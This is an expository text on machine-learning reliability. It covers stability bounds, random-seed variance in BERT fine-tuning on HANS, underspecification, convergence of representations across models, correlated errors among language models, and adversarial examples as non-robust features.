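If a learner always predicts the average of its m training answers, and all answers lie between 0 and 1, leaving out one answer moves its prediction by at most 1/m. β is then at most 1/m if the loss is the distance from the right answer. A learner that memorises its examples and answers "no" to everything else is at the other extreme. Removing an example whose answer is "yes" raises its loss on that case from 0 to 1, so β is 1.

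The argument that a small β prevents overfitting compares two almost identical training sets:

1. Take a training set S and one new case z′ from the same distribution. The model's average loss on cases like z′ is its error on new cases.
2. Swap z′ for example i, which gives a second training set S′. The case z′ is new to the model trained on S, but it is a training example for the model trained on S′.
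3. Example i and z′ come from the same distribution, so it makes no difference on average which of them is in the training set. The average loss of A(S′) on z′ therefore equals the average training error.
4. The average gap between the error on new cases and the training error is therefore the average of ℓ(A(S), z′) − ℓ(A(S′), z′). Both terms concern the same case, and the two models differ by one training example.
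5. A swap consists of leaving out one example and adding another. Each of these changes the loss by at most β, so the average gap is at most 2β.

This covers the average over many training sets. For a single training set, Bousquet and Elisseeff show that with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new cases ≤ training error + 2β + (4mβ + M) √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

where M is the largest possible loss. For a training set the size of MNLI, with m = 393,000, M = 1, δ = 0.05 and β = 1/m, the margin is about 1 percentage point. If β is 0.001, the formula gives a margin of about 300 points, which is useless. So β has to shrink about as fast as 1/m.

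The bound does not depend on how many rules the learner could have chosen from, which is an advantage for large networks, since they can fit almost anything. But it is hard to apply to classification. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, β can only be 0 or 1, and it is 0 only for a learner that always returns the same function. Bousquet and Elisseeff avoid this problem by using a loss that also depends on how confidently the model answers. They prove that β is small for several standard methods that penalise complicated solutions.

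A learner can also generalise well without uniform stability. The k-nearest-neighbours method labels a case by a majority vote among the k most similar training examples. One vote can decide the outcome, so in the worst case the method is as unstable as possible. But leaving out a given example changes the answer on a random case with a probability of at most k/m, where m is the number of training examples, and this weaker, average kind of stability is enough for a guarantee. One important class of learners picks the rule with the fewest training errors. Mukherjee, Niyogi and colleagues (2002), in *Statistical Learning*, proved that a form of stability is necessary and sufficient for these learners to approach the best rule available to them as data accumulate. These early results applied only to learners that make no random choices. Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil (2005), in *Stability of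 Randomized Learning Algorithms*, extended the theory to randomised learners, which include neural networks.

The argument fails at step 3 under distribution shift. If the training examples come from MNLI and the new cases from HANS, it matters a great deal which kind is in the training set. A learner that always returned the word-overlap rule, regardless of its data, would have a β of 0 and would not overfit. It would do as well on new MNLI pairs as on its training pairs, but much worse on HANS.

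A very stable learner can have trouble unlearning a spurious cue. MNLI has 128 pairs that give a learner reason to drop the word-overlap rule. If β is 1/393,000, leaving out all of them changes the loss on any case by at most about 0.0003, so the learner would end up with nearly the same model without them. BERT does not seem to be that stable, since extra training on pairs like those in HANS corrected its reliance on the rule.

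### The random seed

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of the small final layer that chooses the label. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MNLI and on HANS pairs where the word-overlap rule gives the wrong answer.

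| Test | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| HANS, all such pairs | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Extra phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors") | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| Passive premise | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The BERT model in the original HANS experiment got 16% of these pairs right. With another seed, the same experiment could have given 5% or 55%, and readers would have drawn quite different conclusions about BERT. They could not have detected this variation from MNLI scores, because all 100 runs scored within 1.2 points of one another.

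*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the runs as two groups, one that used grammar with some success and one that treated a sentence as little more than a bag of words. It cites a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the two groups occupy separate basins, which are regions of good weight settings separated by worse ones. Describing the runs as two groups is a simplification, because scores on all such pairs averaged 28% with a standard deviation of only 12 points, so many runs fell between the two groups.

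### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. If those models behave differently on data from other distributions, the behaviour the developers get depends on chance.

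The simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate of b − 1/d per day, where b is the rate at which an infected person infects others and d is the number of days they stay infectious. Suppose the measured growth rate is 0.2 per day. Two pairs of values fit this equally well: b = 0.3 with d = 10, and b = 0.7 with d = 2. With the first pair, the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and with the second, about 5%. The forecast therefore depends on where the fitting program happened to start.

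D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with structural failure, in which the training data favour the wrong rule. The coloured digits are an example, because colour predicts the training labels better than shape does. Every run should then learn to use colour, so comparing runs with different seeds can miss the problem completely. When a task is underspecified, nothing in the data favours either rule, so different runs can learn different rules and comparing them can expose the problem. The passive sentences in the table look more like a structural failure, because all 100 runs got nearly all of them wrong.

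"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports variation between random seeds in image recognition, medical imaging and language. In one experiment, 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images only weakly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

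### Newer models

Developers have changed both their models and their training methods since BERT and ResNet-50. Even the original result depends partly on how the model was trained. Each of the 100 runs went through the training data three times, but Min and colleagues note that more than ten passes significantly improve BERT's score on HANS.

Results still vary between seeds. In *UNMASK*, three BERT runs that used a method for removing spurious cues scored 51%, 75% and 37% on the word-overlap pairs where the rule is wrong. They averaged 83.7% on MNLI, with a spread of only 0.3 points.

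The largest recent experiment is in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026). Yang and Park pretrained 278 small transformers, identical except for the seed, on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a string of characters, so the models had to learn the map from these statements. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to compute the angle between two lines that connect cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world, and the test mixed cities from both.

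The final pretraining losses of all 278 models were within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 models reached 30%. Pretraining loss would hardly have helped identify them, since only 2 of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15. A test on familiar combinations of cities would hardly have helped either, because the median model scored 89% and many models that failed the mixed test did as well as those that passed.

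The pretraining seed mattered much more than the fine-tuning seed. Yang and Park traced its effect to each model's internal map of the cities. Training two poor models to imitate a good model's internal states raised their accuracy on the mixed test to 27% and 28%, while training them to imitate its outputs left accuracy at about 7%. They got a similar result with Pythia, a family of small open language models pretrained with several seeds. For one version, copying the internal states of a strong seed raised accuracy on unfamiliar two-step questions from 26% to 40%.

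Other recent work finds much less variation. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tests language models on 34 grammatical phenomena, comparing three seeds under 96 training conditions. On a learning score from 0 to 1, the difference between the best and worst seed had a median of 0.02 and was at most 0.16 in nine cases out of ten.

*The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) suggests when to expect large differences between seeds. Its models had to learn a parity rule, which depends on whether a group of bits contains an even number of ones and is harder to learn for larger groups. With groups of four, the models learned the rule at about the same point in training for all seeds. With groups of six and 4,096 examples, close to the limit of what the data could teach, two of three runs of one design learned the rule and the other began to memorise its examples. This fits with underspecification,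 because the seed mattered most where the data only just determined the rule.

A consistent result can still be wrong. In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), models learned a task where rules based on grammatical structure and on word order both worked well in training. In some runs, the model alternated between the two rules, and its accuracy on unfamiliar sentences kept rising and falling. In the stable runs, the model followed one rule consistently, but it could be either.

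All these experiments used small models. Pretraining a large one many times is expensive, so there is little direct evidence of how much the seed matters for the strongest current systems.

### Equal scores, different answers

Two training runs can have the same accuracy and still disagree about individual cases. If each is right on 60% of a test, they may both be right on as little as 20% of it. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, therefore measure consistency, the share of cases on which two runs give the same answer. They fine-tuned a large version of RoBERTa with five random seeds on each of 13 tasks. Pairs of runs agreed on 98% of cases when judging whether a film review is positive, but on only 68% in COPA, a test of cause and effect with two possible answers.

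When two runs disagree on a case, at least one of them is wrong, so if they disagree on a share d of cases, their average accuracy is at most 1 − d/2. For COPA, this maximum is 84%, and the actual average was 73%. By the same reasoning, if two runs are each right 95% of the time, they must agree on at least 90% of cases. But agreement does not guarantee any minimum accuracy, because two runs can give the same wrong answer every time.

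Differences in score between seeds can also be largely luck. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 runs of fine-tuning the smaller BERT model to recognise paraphrases. The runs' error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points on the whole distribution the test set was drawn from. Most of the apparent difference between runs came from how well each happened to suit the particular test questions. For the larger BERT model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so some of its runs really were better than others.

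### Whether retrained models measure the same thing

Scientists also use trained models as instruments, for instance to infer a temperature from other sensors. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, argues that this calls for a further requirement, measurement stability. Let m₁ and m₂ be any two models that the same training and validation procedure would accept. The measurement is stable if

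m₁(o, c) ≈ m₂(o, c)

for every observation o and every context c in which the quantity keeps its meaning. Converting between units, such as Celsius and Fahrenheit, does not count as a difference.

Two models can be equally accurate and still measure the same change differently. Suppose one model reads 2 degrees too high in the cold and 2 degrees too low in the heat, and another does the reverse. Both are always wrong by 2 degrees. If the temperature rises from 0 to 20 degrees, the first model's readings rise by 16 degrees and the second's by 24. A researcher who replaced one with the other halfway through a study could mistake the difference between their readings for a change in the weather.

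Žliobaitė trained two simple models to infer temperature from partly different sets of air-quality sensors. The models had similar errors, gave similarly accurate estimates of their own uncertainty, and were about equally robust to added noise. But the difference between their predictions varied systematically with the true temperature. Standard tests can therefore miss a systematic disagreement between models. Because these two models had different inputs, the result doesn't show how often retraining the same model with a new random seed would produce such a disagreement.

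Žliobaitė concludes that when two acceptable models disagree in this way, neither reading counts as a valid measurement. That seems too strong for temperature, since anyone with a thermometer can check which model is closer. The conclusion is more convincing for quantities that no independent instrument can measure, such as the level of anxiety in a collection of letters, where the only way to check one model may be to compare it with another.

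### The wording of the input

A heuristic h is stable under a rewording T if h(T(x)) = h(x) for the inputs x in question. Stability is desirable only if T leaves the right answer unchanged. The word-overlap rule is stable when someone reorders the words of the hypothesis, which is why it fails on the example of the doctors and the lawyer. So before testing stability, someone has to decide which rewordings preserve the right answer.

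D'Amour and colleagues call tests of this kind contrastive evaluations and use one to look for gender stereotypes. A BERT model scores how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking", and then to "a man is walking". Without a stereotype, the two scores should be about the same. In their runs, the difference between the scores tended to follow the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 depending on the seed, even though all the runs did about equally well on the ordinary test.

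A model's answer can depend as much on the setting of a question as on its wording. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, asked language models to write proofs in a simple logical notation that a computer can check. In one proof, GPT-5.2 inferred A15 from "A16 or A15", an elementary mistake, since A16 could be true and A15 false. When asked separately whether A15 follows from "A16 or A15", the model reliably answered no and gave a counterexample.

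### The epistemic stability index

To measure such conflicts, Arkoudas and Batzoglou compare two sets of a model's judgments. In their experiment, one set consists of n proofs and the other of the model's verdicts on single steps from those proofs. A proof is in conflict if the model rejects at least one of its steps when asked about that step alone. If c proofs are in conflict, the simplest measure of stability is 1 − c/n. Their epistemic stability index (ESI) makes the first few conflicts count for more:

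ESI = 1 − ln(1 + γc/n) / ln(1 + γ)

They set γ to 5. The index is 1 if there are no conflicts and 0 if every proof is in conflict.

Here is an invented set of five proofs with one step each.

| Step in the proof | Is the step valid? | Does the model accept it alone? | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From "A or B" and "not A", infer B | Yes | Yes | No |
| From "if A then B" and A, infer B | Yes | Yes | No |
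| From "A and B", infer A | Yes | Yes | No |
| From "A or B", infer B | No | No | Yes |
| From "if A then B" and "not A", infer "not B" | No | Yes | No |

One proof in five is in conflict, so the simple measure is 0.8 and the index is 1 − ln 2 / ln 6 = 0.61. The last proof is also wrong, but it doesn't lower the index because the model makes the same mistake both times.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou had nine models each write proofs for 300 problems. They took one faulty step from every proof with a logical error and asked the model that had written it whether the step was valid. All nine models rejected every faulty step they were shown and rated the questions as easy, with averages between 1.2 and 1.7 on a scale from 1 (trivial) to 5.

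| Model | Proofs in conflict, out of 300 | Share (%) | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 58 | 19 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61 | 20 | 0.61 |
| o3 | 79 | 26 | 0.53 |
| Grok 4 | 82 | 27 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91 | 30 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 114 | 38 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.1 | 122 | 41 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 160 | 53 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 54 | 0.27 |

The chance that a GPT-5.2 proof conflicts with the model's own verdicts is 19%, and the chance exceeds 50% only for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Arkoudas and Batzoglou put the GPT-5.2 figure at nearly 40% because they treat the index as a probability, but the index involves a logarithm, so it can't be read that way.

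Because the models rejected all their faulty steps, the number of conflicts here equals the number of proofs with a logical error, and the index is that number rescaled. The index also misses other failures, such as empty proofs, which count as free of conflict because they contain no step to reject. The model o3 sometimes returned empty proofs and solved only 22% of the problems, yet its index is the third highest.

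The finding that models reject their own mistakes is more useful than the index. It means the models knew enough to avoid these errors but failed to use that knowledge while writing a long proof. A developer could therefore have the model check each step separately, though this would not help with mistakes it makes consistently. Arkoudas and Batzoglou acknowledge this trade-off but still consider stability more valuable, since a separate checker can correct the errors.

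### The world over time

A heuristic is stable over time if its reliability stays about the same as the distribution changes from D₁ at one date to D₂ at a later one:

R(h, D₁) ≈ R(h, D₂)

This is universality across distributions, except that the distributions differ by date instead of by hospital. The model, the wording of the question, and the heuristic all stay the same.

Suppose a model answers questions about who leads a country by giving the name that most often accompanied the title in its training data. With good data, this rule gives the right answer on the day training ends. If the office changes hands at random, once every four years on average, the answer has a 78% chance of still being right after one year and a 47% chance after three. The model may keep giving the same name for every seed and every wording, which makes it wrong once the leader has changed.

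Models can also remain similarly accurate while their outputs increasingly disagree. Žliobaitė trained her two temperature models on an earlier period and tested them on a later one, after a gap, because sensor behaviour drifts. The models' errors remained similar to each other in the later period, but the disagreement between their readings became pronounced.

### Stable but wrong, unstable but right

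A rule can be stable in all four ways and still often be wrong. For example, if a program answers "entailment" to every sentence pair, its answers do not depend on any training example, seed or choice of words. Its accuracy is 50% on HANS, and will stay the same over time if the proportion of pairs labeled "entailment" does. Training can also produce a stable rule that is often wrong, as it did with BERT and passive sentences.

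A heuristic can also be reliable but unstable. For example, a method might correctly track who did what to whom except on a random 5% of exact wordings, with a different 5% for each seed. It would be 95% reliable on any large set of sentences, including HANS. But if a tester put each question in 11 different ways, the answer would change at least once for 43% of the questions. A tester who rejected every heuristic that ever changed its answer would reject this one and keep the program that always answers "entailment".

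This kind of instability is also easy to repair with a majority vote. If the errors are independent, the majority answer over the 11 wordings is wrong only about 6 times in a million. Voting doesn't help the program that always answers "entailment", because it gives the same answer to every wording.

How much stability matters therefore depends on the kind of stability. If a learner is stable under changes to one training example, its error on new cases from the same distribution will be close to its training error. This does not guarantee reliability, because the training error may be high or the distribution may change. Reliability does not require this kind of stability either, since a learner that depends heavily on single examples can still happen to produce a good model.

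Agreement between models trained from different seeds is evidence that a heuristic is reliable, but not proof, because the models may all share a mistake. Disagreement is more informative because it proves that some of the models are wrong. An unstable training procedure can still produce a reliable heuristic. Most of the 278 city models failed, but that did not make the best one any worse. A developer needs the procedure to be stable, however, when planning to retrain the model or to use a different copy from the one tested.

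When rewording questions doesn't change the right answers, a model that is reliable on both versions will rarely change its answers. If it is right 95% of the time on each version, its answers can differ on at most 10% of the questions. Frequent changes therefore rule out high reliability on both versions, but stability doesn't establish reliability, because a model can give the same wrong answer each time.

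A heuristic must, by definition, be stable over time to remain as reliable as it is now. Stability ensures future reliability only if the heuristic was reliable to begin with, and nobody can observe stability in advance.

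## Whether independently trained models agree on the heuristic

Independently trained models agree when they learn the same heuristic. "Independently" means only that neither model learned from the other, so their errors may still be correlated. Agreement is unsurprising between training runs that differ only in their random seed, because they share a design and a dataset. It is more striking between models with different designs from different companies.

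Interpretability researchers call agreement between independently trained models universality, which makes it easy to confuse with universality across distributions. Researchers check agreement by comparing several models on the same inputs, and universality across distributions by testing one heuristic on different distributions. All four models that McCoy and colleagues tested in 2019 relied on the word-overlap rule to some degree, so it passes the first check, but it fails the second because it is far less accurate in HANS than in MNLI. A heuristic can also hold across distributions even if only a few training runs find it.

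Models can agree in their answers, in how they represent the inputs internally, or in the circuit that computes the answer. Models that agree in their answers may still differ in the other two. In Gao and colleagues' toy task, a model that adds 2 and a model that subtracts 2 give the same answer to every training example.

The case for trusting a shared heuristic goes as follows:

1. Models trained separately arrive at the same heuristic.
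2. The best explanation is that the heuristic reflects something in the world, since a quirk of one model would not turn up in the others.
3. A heuristic that reflects something in the world is more likely to be reliable.
4. So a heuristic that separately trained models share is more likely to be reliable.

People reason this way about witnesses. If two strangers give the same account of an accident, the account is probably true, unless they both read it in the same newspaper.

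### Shared features and circuits

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed what is now called the universality hypothesis: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A feature is a property of the input that a neuron, or a combination of neurons, responds to. The paper's best examples come from image classifiers. Curve detectors respond to a curved edge at a particular angle. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other, and seem to act as a heuristic for finding the edge of an object against a blurred background. Olah and colleagues found both kinds in four well-known networks with different designs.

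They called this evidence anecdotal because it covered only a couple of simple features. They also pointed out that two neurons can be highly correlated without detecting the same thing. For instance, a fur detector and a dog-body detector will respond to many of the same photographs.

Comparing complete circuits avoids this problem, but it is practical only for very small networks. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained such networks on group operations, which are ways of combining two moves into one. The simplest of their tasks is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. According to their analysis, a network turns each number into a rotation, combines the two rotations, and gives each possible answer c the score

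2 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)

where a and b are the numbers to add, n is the number of hours on the clock, and k is a whole number that sets how far each hour turns the circle. The score reaches its maximum of 2 when c is the right answer. For 9 + 5 on the 12-hour clock, k = 1 and k = 5 both give the answer 2 a full score. But k = 1 gives the wrong answer 3 a score of 1.7, while k = 5 gives it −1.7. Two networks can therefore always give the same answer while computing different numbers on the way.

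Other groups, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects, have their own families of solutions, which use matrices in place of simple rotations. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks of two designs on seven groups. Every network used solutions from the family for its group, but the choice and number of solutions varied with the random seed. They concluded that the networks share a general method (weak universality) but not the same particular circuits (strong universality).

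Even the shared method is in dispute. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) analysed similar networks trained to combine reorderings of five or six objects, and concluded that they use a different algorithm. So premise 1 can be hard to establish even for networks that researchers can analyse completely. Whether it holds also depends on how finely one describes the heuristic, as in the generality problem. For example, the clock networks do not all use "combine rotations with k = 5", though they may all use "combine rotations".

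### Whether representations converge

For large models, researchers usually compare representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes internally for each input. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even when some models are trained on images and others on text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

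One test of whether independently trained models agree uses about a thousand captioned images. For each image, a researcher lists the ten other images that an image model represents most similarly. The researcher then lists the ten other captions that a language model represents most similarly to that image's caption, and counts how many of them belong to the listed images. This neighbour overlap would be about 1% for unrelated models. Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs, so it also accounts for how far apart each model places them.

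Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that CKA is biased towards the hypothesis. Its score rises with the number of neurons per layer, even for representations made of unrelated random numbers. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, which raises the scores of deeper models because they have more pairs to choose from. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions many times so they no longer matched the images, and counted only the part of the score that exceeded what shuffled captions typically produce. Across 204 pairs of image and language models, this reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are coming to agree on which things are near each other, but not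 on how far apart they are.

That conclusion may be premature. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that correcting the best match over all layers can remove a real trend. For one family of language models, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85, but the trend kept its direction when they compared fixed layers. They consider convergence in the stronger sense an open question.

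*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) also challenges the evidence from nearest neighbours. It reports that when the collection of images grows into the millions, image and language models each find a better match for an item, but no longer the same one. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this to the test, because the ten nearest neighbours among millions are much closer to the item than the ten nearest among a thousand, so the models have to agree on finer distinctions. When they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the collection, the overlap stayed nearly stable in some of their tests.

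*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to. Even if two models represent a sentence in the same way, they can apply different heuristics to it. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems. The average CKA between models was 0.88 in the layers before a model's decision and 0.27 in the layers after it.

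They also found that the models' representations were more alike on problems that most of the models failed (a raw CKA score of 0.90) than on problems that most of them solved (0.83). If similar representations were a sign of reliable reasoning, one would expect the opposite. Mathematics was an exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Gröger and colleagues warn against using raw CKA scores, but both groups contained the same models and a little over 200 problems, so model size should have inflated both scores about equally.

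### Common causes

Premise 2 is weak because separately trained models may share training data, design and training goals, as well as the world.

The word-overlap rule shows that models can agree on a heuristic because they share training data. The four models of 2019 had very different designs, but they all learned the rule from MNLI, where it reflected the crowd workers' habits. So premise 3 can fail even where premise 2 is true, because the heuristic may reflect something other than what its users care about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a similar objection to the Platonic hypothesis, which it says risks mistaking spurious correlation for genuine representation.

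Networks can be similar because of their design, even before they have learned anything. Usama and Chang found an average CKA of 0.86 between networks whose weights were still random, higher than the 0.61 they found between trained networks in the same comparison.

Models can also agree because developers train them toward the same goal of predicting text that people wrote. If many people write that humans use only a tenth of their brains, an accurate model will learn to predict that claim, whichever company trains it.

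### How often models make the same mistake

Shared mistakes are good evidence that models' answers have common causes, because the models can't be agreeing just because the answer is right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used records of language models answering multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, it counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong.

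| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer (%) | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42 | 13 |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60 | 33 |

Pairs of models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even across companies and designs, which makes a strong model less useful for checking another strong model.

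Random choice is a weak baseline, however. Question writers try to make some wrong answers tempting, and a tempting answer would attract even models that had nothing in common. Some answer keys also contain errors, and on those questions two models that are both right will count as sharing a mistake. This would affect accurate models most. Kim and colleagues' figures therefore show that models often agree on wrong answers, but not how much of that agreement comes from shared training.

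*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models it tested got the same 160 out of about 12,000 questions wrong. On one of these questions, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine, and on six more, 36 did.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, studied natural language inference, the task on which the word-overlap rule first came to light. Nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged 1,000 pairs from MNLI. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means errors on exactly the same pairs. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

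9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

With this correlation, even an unlimited number of models would provide only as much evidence as about 2.6 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. About half of these errors came from answering "contradiction" too readily, which looks like a shared heuristic. In each of the three most correlated pairs of models, the two models came from different companies.

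Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so the human majority is not always a clear standard for correctness. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes. Agreement among the models did carry some information, since they were right on 91% of the 319 pairs where they were unanimous, while their majority was right on 63% of the rest.

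Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models in a larger group fail together. On open-ended mathematics and coding questions, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that this happened 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the pairwise correlations predicted. On multiple-choice questions, by contrast, at least one model almost always got the answer right.

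A model's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence than agreement between models, since every answer comes from the same training. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed experiments that put each question to a model 50 times. On 77% of difficult science questions, GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those answers were wrong.

### What a second model adds

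Suppose two models each answer yes-or-no questions with an error rate of p. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for joint errors that in this case becomes

P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between the errors. The term p² is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the other term is the extra overlap from common causes. The probability that both are right is then 1 − 2p + P(both wrong). On a yes-or-no question, two models that are both wrong always agree, so

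P(right | they agree) = P(both right) / (P(both right) + P(both wrong))

The table gives the results, in per cent, for two models that are each right 80% of the time.

| Correlation of errors | Both right | Both wrong | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 4 | 94 |
| 0.25 | 68 | 8 | 89 |
| 0.39 | 70 | 10 | 87 |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 80 |

If two models' errors are independent, the second model's agreement raises confidence in an answer from 80% to 94%. At the average correlation that Kohli measured, agreement raises confidence to 87%, about half the gain, and at a correlation of 1 it doesn't raise confidence at all.

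When a question has more than two options, two models can be wrong in different ways, so their agreement is stronger evidence that they are right. With four options, independent errors and evenly spread wrong answers, two agreeing models would be right 98% of the time. If their errors had a correlation of 0.39 and they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong, as on Helm, two agreeing models would be right 92% of the time.

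Adding more models can make unanimity less trustworthy. Suppose 10% of the yes-or-no questions are swaps like the one about the doctors and the lawyer, and every model gets them wrong by using the word-overlap rule. On the other 90%, each model independently makes a mistake one time in nine, so each is right 80% of the time overall. When two such models agree, they are right 86% of the time, but when nine are unanimous, they are right only 76% of the time. Each added model makes it more likely that at least one will get a non-swap question wrong, so unanimous right answers become rarer, while the models still all give the same wrong answer on every swap.

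Choosing the second model from another company seems to reduce shared errors only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families on true and false claims, reading the models' verdicts from their internal states. With one method of reading them, the average error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% against 9.8%. With another method, it was higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9% against 8.4%. A less correlated second model can be a worse check if it makes more mistakes.

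Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They ask both models about a claim and, separately, about its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the method misses the error. A systematically wrong heuristic could easily produce such answers.

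### Features that people cannot see

Independently trained networks agree on some image features that still seem untrustworthy. Researchers discovered these features through adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network fail. In one case, a change too slight for people to notice made a network classify a photograph of a panda as a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence. An image altered to make one network fail often makes others fail too, and they often give it the same wrong label. This is evidence against researchers' initial assumption that networks made such mistakes because they had learned accidental patterns in their particular training images.

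Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offered an explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. In one experiment, they altered each training image slightly until a network assigned it to some other class, and then relabelled the image with that class. A photograph that still looked like a dog to people might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images classified ordinary, correctly labelled photographs far better than chance. The alterations must therefore have contained features that go with cats in ordinary photographs, even though people cannot see them.

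In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed what they call non-robust features from the training images. A feature is non-robust if a tiny deliberate change to the image can make it point to the wrong class. Networks trained on the resulting images were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images. Any network can find non-robust features in the original data, which also explains why the same altered image fools many networks.

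A heuristic that uses these features is highly reliable on new, ordinary photographs, and separately trained networks share it. But its reliability can fall close to zero when an attacker makes small changes to the photographs. Neither level of reliability shows whether the networks have discovered something about cats.

### Buckner's theory of artefacts

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that researchers cannot answer that question yet because they have considered only two options, signal and noise. Signal means real properties of the things in the picture, and noise means accidental variation. The features that Ilyas and colleagues found help a network classify new images, which noise would not do, so they are not just noise. But they could be artefacts, which are products of the processing method that can still be useful for prediction.

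Lens flare is an example. The bright spots in a photograph taken towards the sun are a good guide to where the sun is, but they come from light passing through the lens and were not in the scene. Another example is the Gibbs phenomenon. When an engineer approximates a sudden jump in a signal by adding up smooth waves, the result overshoots at the jump, however many waves the engineer adds. The overshoot shows accurately where the jump is but misleads about the signal's height there.

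People know what causes lens flares, so they do not mistake them for objects, but they lack comparable knowledge about most of the features that networks use. Buckner warns against dismissing a feature because people cannot see it, since many birds see colours in one another's feathers, which look uniformly dull to humans. He makes the same point about Goodman's riddle, arguing that people may prefer "green" to "grue" because of what was useful to their ancestors, and that a network might find other categories that predict just as well.

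An artefact can also be reliable. Someone who always uses the same camera can locate the sun by the lens flare for years. The difference between signal and artefact matters when the camera changes, or when someone wants to change the world rather than just predict it, since removing the flare from a photo does not move the sun. Buckner therefore proposes intervention as one test. If a network predicts how a protein folds from an obscure pattern in the protein, and chemists can produce a chosen fold by changing that pattern, the pattern is probably not an artefact. He allows that the test may be too strict for some sciences.

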